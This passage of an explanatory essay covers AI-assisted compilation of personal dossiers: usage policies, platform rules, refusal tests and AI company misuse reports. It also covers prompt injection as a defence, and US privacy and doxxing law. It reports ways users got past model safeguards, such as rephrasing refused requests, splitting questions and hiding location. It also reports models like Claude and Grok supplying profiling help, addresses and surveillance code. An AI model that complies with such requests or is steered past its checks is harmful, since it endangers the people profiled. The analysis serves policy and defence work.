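OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban face recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them, and identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other physical traits. Another rule bans classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits. A product like Civly's, which scores candidates' personalities from their posts, would seem to break that rule if it ran on OpenAI's models.

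The policies also ban political campaigning. Read literally, that ban covers much of opposition research, even a file of only a legislator's votes. Yet in the Anchor Change survey of campaign workers, 65% used AI for research. Some of them presumably use ChatGPT, so OpenAI either reads its rule more narrowly than the wording suggests or doesn't enforce it against routine research.

How the policy applies to dossiers depends mostly on the word "private". OpenAI states no exception for public information or public figures, but a user can argue that a file compiled from deeds, minutes and a concert programme contains nothing private. OpenAI doesn't specify whether public facts become private once someone combines them. Woodrow Hartzog complained that the law has no fixed definition of "public", and a company that bans the misuse of "private" information has the same problem with defining its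 term.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI's rules at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might have left room for police and intelligence agencies to do any monitoring the law allows. The current privacy clause requires the authorization of the person concerned, which a court order doesn't supply. But OpenAI can approve exceptions for security and law enforcement customers one at a time, subject to separate principles that cover mass domestic surveillance.

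Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product. The current version is dated November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In its September threat report, Anthropic said the policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, including "building dossiers on activists, journalists, and political dissidents", which is more specific than anything in OpenAI's text.

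Anthropic's help page *Using agents according to our usage policy*, archived in December 2025, applies the rules to agents. Users may not have an agent track people's movements or online activity without notice or consent. They also may not have it compile personal information into profiles based on "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". A weekly choir rehearsal is surely a personal circumstance, so this wording covers the health officer's case better than a ban on private information does.

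Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 is shorter and leans on the law.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 texts | Google, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling profiles | Barred for private or sensitive information without the person's authorization | Barred without consent | Barred where it uses personal data without legally required consent |
| Locating people | No separate rule, but monitoring is barred | Agents may not track movements without notice or consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
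| Face recognition | No databases without consent, no live identification in public | Listed among barred surveillance uses of agents | No biometrics without legally required consent |
| Journalists and activists | Not named | No profiles, scores or dossiers | Not named |
| Exceptions | None for public facts or public figures; approved partners | Political research; some government contracts | Possible for education, documentary work, science, art or a large public benefit |

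Google's is the only exception in the table that would clearly help a reporter who wants a profile of a mayor. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, allows political research but bars "voter and campaign targeting". A campaign's file on a rival candidate could be either, depending on how the campaign uses it.

The other developers' terms are less detailed. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, forbids collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. The policy xAI published for Grok in January 2025 simply forbids violating a person's privacy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 the same month under the MIT license, a standard software license that sets no limits on use.

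Several of these rules rely on privacy law to define what they forbid. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes a March 2026 version of a similar Anthropic clause, which bars violating "privacy rights as defined by applicable privacy laws". Such a clause forbids very little in a country whose law gives people few rights over public records.

### What publishing platforms remove

Meta once let Facebook and Instagram users post a private home address if it was already "publicly available", for example in a public record or several news outlets. The company asked its Oversight Board, which it created to review its content decisions, whether it should allow this. In February 2022 the Board advised Meta to drop the exception because the harm is hard to undo once an address is circulating. Meta agreed that April and said it would make the change by the end of the year.

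This rule preserves the practical obscurity of a home address. The address stays in the county's deed register, where a determined person can find it, but nobody may post it on Facebook. Meta also decided to allow photographs of the outside of a home that is the focus of a news story, except when someone posts them to organize a protest against the resident. The same photograph may therefore be allowed in one post and banned in another, depending on the purpose of the post.

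X also bans posting home addresses. In March 2024, shortly after activists named a man they said drew the neo-Nazi comic StoneToss, it extended the ban to the names of people behind anonymous accounts. The rule applies whatever the account has posted, whereas David Douglas would ask whether naming the man exposed wrongdoing that mattered to the public.

Reddit bans personal information, with an exception for public figures. Users may link to a member of Congress's professional contact page, for instance, as long as they don't invite harassment. GitHub, which hosts text files as well as software, bans posting people's phone numbers and physical addresses. It can also treat other material as an invasion of privacy when the context is intimidation.

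Like any ban on disclosure, these rules would not have helped with the note in the health officer's mailbox. A site such as Canary Mission also has its own web address, so it can publish without Reddit's permission.

Social platforms also supply much of what goes into a dossier. *Profiling for Pennies* reviewed the privacy terms and AI disclosures of ten large platforms that have built language models into their services, and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for those models. In several incidents, AI search tools kept showing profiles of people, sometimes with phone numbers, after the original posts had been deleted. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms. Some never replied, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

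### Why the rule is hard to apply

Suppose a reporter and a stalker both ask an AI model where the health officer spends her Tuesday evenings. The reporter has heard that she missed an emergency meeting during the outbreak. Their requests can be worded identically, and the model can't check any explanation they add. A model that accepted every explanation would help the stalker, but refusing everyone would also turn away the reporter, an old friend who has lost touch, and the health officer herself, who may want to know what strangers can find.

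The numbers make this worse. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day about named people, and 100 come from users who mean harm. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in 100 will be right. If the filter improves until it wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 1,000, it will still stop about 1,000 people in order to catch those 90. (All these figures are invented, but harmful requests are surely a small minority.)

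The parent can also get his file without asking for one. He can ask separately who sings alto in the community choir, when the choir rehearses, and why the health board moved its meetings. Each question is harmless, and refusing to answer any of them would look absurd. If a filter has a 5% chance of flagging each of four such questions, independently, it has about a 19% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95^4). Blocking one question stops only a quarter of the work, which the parent can finish with a search engine.

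A company can detect more misuse by reviewing an account's questions over time than by judging each one separately. Questions about the same woman's job, hobbies, car and evening routine over a week are more suspicious together than any one of them is alone. But to find such patterns, the company has to store and analyze what its users ask, which means compiling files on them. A user can also avoid detection by dividing the questions between two companies.

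Agents are dangerous here because they can conveniently do the whole job for the user, but this also makes them easier for developers to monitor than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. An agent that plans the search, opens the pages and writes up the result leaves a record of the whole task in one place, including its purpose if the user has stated one.

### What models refuse in practice

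*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how ChatGPT's public website responded to requests for surveillance help between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 (60%) of the study's 55 undisguised, plain-language requests. The replies rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested a way to do the task that would respect people's privacy.

Hussain read every response in full instead of scoring them with software. Some replies began by declining but then supplied detailed instructions or working code, with a short ethical caveat. A test that checked only for refusal phrases would have counted those replies as refusals.

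The 60% is not the share of dossier requests that ChatGPT accepts. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, disinformation and surveillance software as well as the profiling of individuals. They were revised after early versions were tried on ChatGPT, and the study's stated aim was to show what the system could produce rather than to estimate how often it complies. The study also tested advice, and a chatbot that explains how profiling works helps the parent much less than an agent that returns a finished file.

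Some of the requests could have come from people doing lawful work, such as designing a face recognition system that uses several cameras. SocialHarmBench, an earlier set of 585 test requests on social and political harms, left out any that might be innocent, which makes a model's answers easier to score. But companies find ambiguous requests the hardest to judge, so a test without them can make the problem seem closer to solved than it is.

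OpenAI lists no changes to the privacy rules in its latest policy revision, so largely the same rules probably applied when Hussain ran the test. If so, in at least some of the 33 cases, ChatGPT gave help that OpenAI's own rules seem to forbid.

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, each followed by the word "address". Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them and an out-of-date one for another seven. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined the same kind of request. The test is a year old and small, but the contrast suggests that developers can readily make a chatbot refuse to look up a private person's address, and that xAI had either not tried or not succeeded.

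Other evidence points to weak enforcement at xAI. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) discusses people who used Grok to undress women in photographs without the women's consent. xAI had said it would suspend such users, but the study found little had been done to stop them.

In the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, Claude refused to plan covert interrogations or create fake personas in bulk, but still helped profile and recruit people. The police academy student got past a refusal by rephrasing the request. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the cases to train its models and build new safeguards.

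Claude refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but agreed to many of their requests for surveillance software. A request for a profile names a person and often includes a motive, while a request for code that collects account names from web pages looks like an ordinary programming job. Yet the finished program can be used to profile far more people than any single answer could.

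### Defenses in models and on web pages

*Profiling for Pennies* traces the exposure it measured to six properties of public information. Pages stay online for years, link to one another, can be read by software, refer to identifiable people, imply things they don't state, and can be combined into a fuller picture. Each property suggests a place to intervene, and the researchers tested or proposed measures for AI companies, the people being profiled, and the organizations that publish the pages.

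An AI company can instruct its model not to build profiles, or it can remove details such as addresses from the text that the model retrieves. The instruction works only if the model recognizes a profile even when a user asks for it in parts. Removing addresses works even if the user lies about their purpose, since the model can't report an address it never received. But it would also stop people from finding a dentist's office or checking a candidate's residence, unless the software could tell those addresses apart from the dangerous ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can undo both measures, because they control the model's instructions and what it reads.

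People can try to disrupt AI agents that profile them by placing text on their own web pages. A language model receives a web page and the user's request as the same kind of text, and it sometimes treats words on the page as instructions. Attackers exploit this weakness to hijack other people's agents, a technique called prompt injection. *Profiling for Pennies* assessed the same technique as a defense against automated profiling.

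The idea is ingenious, but it probably won't work for long. Criminals can use instructions on web pages to make agents steal from users, so developers are working hard to make agents ignore such instructions, and every improvement will weaken this defense. It also works only on pages that the person controls. The health officer could add such text to a blog, but not to the choir's website or the county's minutes, which are the pages that exposed her. Planting false facts, the other form of self-defense, did little to protect the volunteer who tried it in the study by Paleka and colleagues.

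Publishers could also reduce the links between pages and strip out metadata, such as the location stored in a photograph. The choir could list its altos by first name. The health board could record that it had moved its meetings without saying who was busy in the evenings. These small changes would hardly be noticed, and they would hinder any searcher, including one using an open-weight model. But publishers have little reason to make them. *Profiling for Pennies* observes that universities, employers and community groups publish such details to promote themselves or keep a record, don't regard them as a breach of privacy and are unwilling to delete them. Copies of old pages also stay in archives.

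### Bans and what continues after them

When a model's refusals don't stop a user, the company can still close the account. Anthropic banned the users in every surveillance case it described in September 2026, including 16 accounts tied to the two Iranian units. It also built detectors for their methods and in some cases passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities.

Companies sometimes catch misuse early or with each other's help. Anthropic caught a commercial surveillance platform while it was still being tested. The platform was aimed at social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and its operator had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, had been used against real people. In a Kenyan case of political propaganda, Anthropic found the account after OpenAI warned it about a banned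 user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

The tip also shows that a ban may achieve little by itself. A person whose account is closed can open another. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an analysis from the digital rights community anoni.net, notes that some of the users in Anthropic's report hid their location to get around its regional restrictions. Criminals in one of the hacking cases didn't need their own account, because they stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. The service received a legitimate customer's credentials.

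In Mali, the ban came after the work was finished. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognize a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the part of the software that writes dossiers.

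Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design. The ban had no effect on the platform, Lakana 360, because it runs on language models installed on its operators' own machines. Lakana 360 mostly collects intercepted communications rather than public pages, but an agent that searches the web could also be designed with Claude's help and then run on its operators' machines.

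An AI company can usefully refuse to help with software like this only while someone is writing it, and Claude's safeguards were weakest at that stage in the Iranian case. A company that blocks explicit requests for dossiers but allows the code stops the smaller part of the problem, and banning users later can't recover code they already have.

For users who can't build a platform, open-weight models are an easier way to avoid enforcement. OpenAI read status reports on Chinese police operations that already relied mainly on such models for their AI work. DeepSeek can't cut off someone who has downloaded its model. To enforce even strict terms, such as Meta's for Llama, a developer would have to find out about misuse on a private computer and then sue.

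Bans are still useful. They delay operators, and a user who has to set up a model and connect it to search tools needs some skill, which the angry parent may lack. He would probably give up after a ban, but one evening of questions is unlikely to get him banned. A security bureau is easier to catch, but it has enough staff to continue elsewhere.

### Warnings, refusals and evidence

Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists, responded to Anthropic's report in October 2026 with *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They called on the leading AI companies to help stop governments from using their products against critics abroad. They want companies to treat such use as a separate category of threat from domestic surveillance and propaganda. They base their proposals on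 the UN's guiding principles for business, which ask companies to address human rights harms they are involved in.

One proposal is to warn the targets. Google and Apple already tell users when they believe a government is attacking their accounts. But those companies are warning their own customers, and a cardinal or exiled activist targeted with Claude may never have used it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

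A general warning spares the company from having to find each person, which would require some identity resolution of its own, but it is much less useful than a specific one. Exiled Uyghur journalists already assume that Chinese officials are watching them, so a general warning gives them nothing to act on, whereas a list of what was in the file could help them change a routine or warn a relative. In earlier interviews, the researchers also found that digital threats cause fear and isolation and lead people to withdraw from activism, and a vague warning might have some of the same effects. But a specific notice can be dangerous. The ten citizens whom Claude named for the police student live in China, where a message from an American AI company could bring them more police attention.

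The researchers credit Anthropic with stopping several operations before they grew, but note that rephrased requests sometimes got past Claude. They advise companies to look for tasks that occur together, rather than rely on the vocabulary of repression, which an operator can easily drop. These tasks are monitoring social media, working out where people are, looking for their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. According to anoni.net's analysis, the researchers think this combination can point to an operation even when each task looks ordinary.

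This is a sensible answer to divided requests, at least when one account makes all of them. It should produce fewer false alarms than a filter that judges each question separately, because few people need all four tasks for the same group. But some do, such as a human rights organization that tracks a militia by monitoring its members' posts, locating them from photographs, recording their allegiances and looking for those who might talk. The volunteers behind ICE List do several of these things too. A detector can flag such accounts for an investigator, but someone at the company must then decide which side of a political conflict it is willing to serve.

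The researchers also want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including the evidence of who was behind it. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net analysis, bases this recommendation on the lawsuits and criminal investigations already brought over digital repression that led to physical harm. A victim in such a case may have no other way to prove that a file existed. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains contested.

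A company that keeps evidence of misuse also keeps the personal information in it. A complete record of the Iranian units' work could include the identities and political views of people they profiled, and it would be valuable to the same governments if anyone stole it. Storing the record separately, limiting who can open it and setting a date for deletion would reduce that risk. But deleting it too soon could destroy the proof before a target learns there is anything to sue over, especially if nobody has warned them.

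By November 8, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals. The researchers suspect that the other three companies see operations similar to those Anthropic has reported, but outsiders can't compare them without a standard reporting format. Even full cooperation would leave gaps in the evidence. Anthropic can keep a record of how the consultant built Lakana 360, but the list of people whose phone numbers officials have since typed into the system is on a computer in Mali.

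## What United States law can and cannot do about true information

Suppose the angry parent finishes his file on the health officer and posts it on his own website, where no platform's rules apply. It contains five items:

1. her home address, from a property deed
2. her divorce filing, in which her former husband accused her of heavy drinking
3. a bankruptcy from twelve years ago, from federal court records
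4. the name of her daughter's school, from a newsletter that congratulated prizewinners
5. a pseudonymous forum account that defended the school closure, which an AI agent linked to her

A lawyer would probably tell her she has little chance of winning damages or getting the file taken down. American law on harmful speech mostly deals with lies, threats and broken confidences, and the file may contain none of them.

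### Defamation

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must also prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

The information about the address, the bankruptcy and the school is true, so the health officer has no claim over it. The accusation of drinking may be false, but it appears in the file only as something her husband alleged in court. Most states protect fair and accurate reports of court records, even when the records contain falsehoods.

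The forum account is the item most likely to be wrong. If the agent matched it to the wrong woman, the file contains a false statement about the health officer, though she would still have to show that it hurt her reputation. Under the actual malice rule, a parent who believed the agent's "very high confidence" label and checked nothing is probably not liable, because he had no serious doubts. He would be more likely to be liable if he had checked, found contradictions and published anyway.

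True statements can also defame someone through what they imply. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper had reported that a woman found her husband at Mrs. Nichols's home and shot Mrs. Nichols. The article left out that Mr. Nichols and two neighbors were there too, so readers would naturally suspect an affair. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the truth of each statement was no defense if the article as a whole gave a false impression.

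This doctrine is the closest defamation law comes to addressing selective publication, such as printing nine posts out of ten thousand. But many courts also require evidence that the writer intended or endorsed the false implication. The health officer might have a case if the parent wrongly suggested that drinking had bankrupted her, but a bare list of five facts implies much less.

### Private facts and emotional distress

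The tort of public disclosure of private facts applies to true statements. In most states, the plaintiff must show that the defendant gave wide publicity to a private matter, that a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive, and that the public has no legitimate interest in the matter. A few states, including North Carolina, don't recognize the tort.

Her privacy claim fails for the deed, the divorce filing and the bankruptcy because courts generally don't treat facts in open public records as private. The claim is less certain for the school, since only a few hundred people may have read the newsletter. Her best chance is the forum account, because nobody had publicly connected it to her, but much would depend on what she wrote. Posts about her own depression would be much easier to protect than posts about a closure she ordered as health officer, because residents have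 an obvious interest in her views on the closure.

She could also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. The Supreme Court has made this claim very hard for public officials to win. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a magazine's crude parody of a preacher, it held that officials and public figures can't recover for a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) protected people who had picketed near a Marine's funeral, even though the father who sued them was a private citizen, because their signs addressed public issues. A child's school has no bearing on any public issue, so the daughter might have a better claim than her mother. But a court may not find it outrageous to name a school without comment.

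### Threats, stalking and doxxing statutes

Criminal liability depends more on the parent's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

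Nothing in the file expresses an intention to hurt the health officer. The note in her mailbox, "Tuesdays, seven to nine", is a closer case, though it contains less information. Its writer delivered it to her home, and a jury might conclude that he knew how she would read it.

Stalking laws usually require a course of conduct, which under the federal statute means at least two acts. The acts must be done with intent to harm, harass or intimidate, and must cause reasonable fear or substantial emotional distress. A single posting probably isn't enough. If the parent also left the note and then waited outside the church hall, prosecutors could present all three acts together.

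Doxxing statutes apply to publication itself. The federal statute protects federal employees and a few other groups, such as jurors and witnesses, but not county officials. Prosecutors tried to use it against the women who followed an ICE officer home. Some state statutes also protect only certain groups. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025), a legal blog's extract from a court opinion, quotes laws that punish people who publish the address of a judge or police officer "with the intent to coerce, intimidate, or harass". Illinois has a broader law, in force since 2024, that lets any victim sue a person who publishes their identifying details, including addresses and social media accounts, intending others to use them for harassment, if serious harm follows.

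The parent can weaken any such case by writing "Parents deserve to know who closed their school" at the top of the file. The Santa Monica man who posted an ICE lawyer's address was easier to convict because he had urged people to swat her. Intent requirements therefore work best against people who state their intent openly. Even then, these laws mainly cover the address, and perhaps the school and the forum account, but would rarely cover an old bankruptcy.

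### Why the Constitution protects accurate publication

Legislators can't simply drop the intent requirement, because the First Amendment restricts punishment for publishing the truth. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter had named a teenage girl who died after a rape, using indictments that a court clerk showed him. The Supreme Court held that a state can't punish the accurate publication of information from court records open to the public. Items 2 and 3 in the health officer's file come from such records.

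*Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) extended protection beyond official records. Newspapers in West Virginia had learned the name of a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate by asking witnesses, police and a prosecutor. The Court sided with the newspapers, ruling that a state may punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order". In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), it applied this test and sided with a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a report left in a sheriff's pressroom. The Court agreed that protecting victims was important, but objected that Florida's law imposed liability automatically and applied only to mass media.

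*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) dealt with the broadcast of illegally obtained information. A radio host played a recording of a phone call between two union negotiators, which an unknown person had intercepted. The Court protected the broadcast because the host had no part in the interception and the call was about a public matter, a dispute over teachers' pay. The ruling would help a newspaper that received hacked files about a senator's official conduct, but it gives much less protection to a compiler who pays to search stolen customer records for evidence of an affair.

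*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the Supreme Court case that matters most to data brokers. Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Court struck the law down and remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. A broad reading of that remark could protect compiling a dossier as well as publishing it. The privacy group EPIC argues for a narrower reading in its brief in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), saying that *Sorrell* concerned only laws that discriminate by viewpoint. Vermont had singled out drug marketers, which gives EPIC's reading some support, but the Court's language about information was general.

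### Laws against publishing home addresses

A home address is the most dangerous item in the health officer's file, so it is the true information a state has the best case for restricting. Legislators have tried several kinds of restriction.

| Law | Whom it protects | When a publisher becomes liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California takedown law | Elected and appointed officials | 48 hours after an official's demand | Federal judge blocked it in 2017 |
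| New Jersey's Daniel's Law | Judges, prosecutors, police, child protection investigators and their families | More than ten business days after written notice | Upheld against one journalist in 2025; wider challenge pending |
| West Virginia's Daniel's Law, damages section | Judges, prosecutors, public defenders and police | At once, if a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm | Struck down in 2025; appeals court agreed in 2026 |
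| Federal judicial security act | Federal judges and their families | After a written request | In force |

Courts have long treated publishing an address as speech, as federal judges did in cases about police officers in Washington State in 2003 and Florida in 2010. In *Ostergren v. Cuccinelli* (2010), a federal appeals court protected a privacy campaigner who had posted Virginia land records containing people's Social Security numbers. She was protesting the government's decision to put those records online.

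*Publius v. Boyer-Vine*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, concerned a blogger who had listed the home addresses and phone numbers of legislators who voted for gun restrictions. Under the state law at issue, an official demanding removal had to describe the threat or fear for safety behind the demand, The Volokh Conspiracy explains. The recipient then had to remove the information, keep it from reappearing and not pass it to anyone in any medium. Legislators had reported threats, but the judge found that the information was of public interest and that the law was too broad, according to the First Amendment Coalition.

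By then WordPress had already complied with the demand. Eric Goldman's blog post *Constitution Protects Publication of Politicians’ Home Address/Phone Number* recounts that the company promptly removed the list, although federal law would probably have protected it from liability if it had refused. The owner of a Massachusetts message board, where a user had reposted the list, also complied. A takedown law can therefore suppress speech for months before a court finds it unconstitutional, because a hosting company has little to gain from defending one user's post.

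New Jersey's law fared better in *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Kratovil, a local editor, was preparing a story about a police director who lived a two-hour drive from the city he served. An election official sent Kratovil the director's voter record with the address blacked out and later released the full version, apparently by mistake. Kratovil gave copies to the city council, and the director sent him a notice under Daniel's Law.

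The court agreed that the address was true, lawfully obtained and related to a matter of public concern, but still let the state forbid its publication. Kratovil could report that the director lived in Cape May but couldn't print the house number, which readers didn't need to judge the commute. The ruling closely matches David Douglas's condition that a justified disclosure should reveal no more than necessary. One drawback is that readers can't check for themselves whether the director lives there.

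The federal act is named after the same victim, Daniel Anderl, the son of Judge Esther Salas. A lawyer with a grudge against her killed him at her home in 2020. The act bars brokers from selling federal judges' personal details and requires others to remove them on request, with an exception for news and other speech on public matters. The protected details include addresses and the schools that judges' children attend.

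None of these surviving laws would help the health officer, and New Jersey's list of protected officials also leaves out legislators like those shot in Minnesota. New Jersey's law survived partly because the court counted its narrow list as evidence of careful drafting. Extending the list to every official who might face threats would protect more people but make the law harder to defend in court. States can avoid this problem by keeping addresses out of their own records. In 2020, for example, California opened its address confidentiality program to public health officers after many received threats during the pandemic. This restricts what the government releases without punishing anyone for speaking, but it can't remove copies already in circulation.

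### The Daniel's Law suits against data brokers

About 19,000 people have assigned their rights under New Jersey's law to Atlas Data Privacy, a company that sends removal notices for them and shares any damages with them. Atlas and several police and correctional officers sued dozens of companies, including Zillow and Thomson Reuters, for ignoring notices. Damages start at $1,000 per violation, so a company that ignored one notice from each of those 19,000 people could owe at least $19 million.

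The companies responded that the whole law is unconstitutional. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, focused on whether a company could be liable without being at fault. If so, the law might be too broad. A cautious company with ten business days to respond might also take down lawful information to be safe. But the judges acknowledged that the law may have little chilling effect, because it is easy to tell whether something is a protected person's address.

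In August 2026, answering a question from the Third Circuit, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) that a plaintiff need not prove any particular mental state to win actual damages under Daniel's Law. The trial judge had upheld the law by reading a negligence requirement into it, partly because he thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. Without that requirement, he warned, a company could owe damages because a natural disaster made it miss the law's deadline. The state court refused to rewrite the statute, noting that legislators had deliberately removed such a requirement in 2022. It left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

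First Amendment experts thought this answer had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. Both sides can cite the West Virginia case, in which Judge Michael Urbanski struck down a section that let officials sue people-search sites without first asking for removal. He pointed out that the operator of a nationwide site can't know which of the people listed once served as police officers in West Virginia. He also rejected the argument that the listings were mere advertising, since newspapers also use information to attract customers.

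On October 27, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld his decision. *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the court objected to the law's lack of notice and of any knowledge requirement, and that the ruling could influence the New Jersey litigation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), which lost the rap-sheet case in 1989, had urged the Fourth Circuit to rule this way. *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (RCFP, 2026) explains that the group complained that the law had no exemption for news reporting.

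New Jersey's law does require notice, which was Urbanski's main reason for calling it better drafted. A company that receives a notice and ignores it for two weeks can hardly claim it didn't know. The Third Circuit could decide that the notice requirement is protection enough, even though the law formally requires no fault. It could equally decide that no one should owe $1,000 for missing a deadline because of a computer failure.

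The Third Circuit had not yet ruled when the Fourth Circuit issued its decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that in September the Third Circuit let the parties continue gathering evidence during the appeal. The outcome of that appeal also matters to campaigns. In April 2026, a federal court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law as applied to Sterling Data, a Democratic fundraising company, while accepting that the law regulated political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

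New Jersey also has a broader data broker law, which took effect in June 2026 and bans certain sales of sensitive data. Brokers don't have to register until spring, and regulators have promised to consider complaints that the law is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

### One disclosure at a time

New Jersey's legislators recorded that the man who killed Daniel Anderl, a judge's son, "had compiled a dossier of personal information about the judge". The law they passed covers only home addresses and unpublished home phone numbers. It wouldn't apply to a page that listed a judge's church, gym and usual route to work.

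Under nearly all the laws that might help the health officer, a court considers each fact separately. It asks whether the bankruptcy is true, whether the school is private information and whether the address belongs to a protected official. It may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though a stranger could use the complete file to find her and her daughter and to choose the accusations that would hurt her most. The Supreme Court recognized the danger of compilation in its rap-sheet ruling, but that ruling gives her no claim against a private person who makes a file.

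Courts consider context, but context can help the publisher more than the target. In *Kratovil*, the court treated the address as a matter of public concern because the planned story was about such a matter. A compiler could try the same argument for a file that has the health officer's emails about the closure on the first page and her daughter's school on the fifth.

A legislature could make it a crime to compile a file on someone with intent to harass. The intent requirement would make the law easier to defend in court, although a broad reading of *Sorrell* would still leave it open to challenge. The law would be harder to enforce, because the police would seldom learn about a file until someone used it, and by then stalking or threat law might already apply.

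### Whether other laws could reach the whole file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates companies that compile information about people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. These companies must follow accuracy procedures, and they generally can't report a bankruptcy more than ten years old. If a background-check company had prepared the health officer's file for an ordinary employer, it would probably have had to leave out item 3, even though the record is true and public.

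In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), decided after *Sorrell*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania upheld the time limits against a First Amendment challenge, partly because a report sold to an employer isn't a contribution to public debate. The same reasoning would help defend a law aimed at companies that sell dossiers to private clients, but not one aimed at files posted for everyone to read. The act also doesn't apply to someone who compiles a file for his own use. The federal rule that regulators withdrew in 2025 was meant to extend the act to data brokers in general.

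About twenty states have passed privacy acts, which mostly apply to businesses above a certain size. These acts typically exempt publicly available information, a weakness they share with California's Delete Act. In 2022, however, California's attorney general concluded that a business must tell a person, on request, what it has inferred about them from public records, even if it need not disclose the records. On that view, the link between the health officer and the forum account could count as personal information even though every post behind it was public. But she could use this right only against a business, and she would have to know which one to ask.

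She might also sue the company whose AI agent did the work. The most useful precedent is *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Docusearch, an online information broker, sold Amy Boyer's workplace address to a man who was obsessed with her, and he went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that a broker must take reasonable care when disclosing such details to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable result of selling them. This duty applied even though the address was accurate and anyone could have seen Boyer going to work.

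An AI company that gives a person's home address to an anonymous customer is in a similar position to Docusearch. But Docusearch sold one named woman's details as a product, while an AI company sells a general tool and can't easily tell a stalker from an old friend. The ruling also binds only New Hampshire's courts. Boyer's family sued over her death, and a health officer who has suffered only fear would find it harder to prove damages.

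The company might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for information other people provide. That defense seems strong if the agent only returns the choir's web page. It is weaker if the agent writes that the health officer will be in the church hall on Tuesday, because no one else provided that sentence. A company also cannot be sure that courts will treat a model's output as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death.

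This route could at least give AI companies a reason to refuse the most dangerous requests. It would not affect a parent running an open-weight model at home, and a broad duty of care might lead companies to also refuse requests from reporters.

### Files compiled by the government

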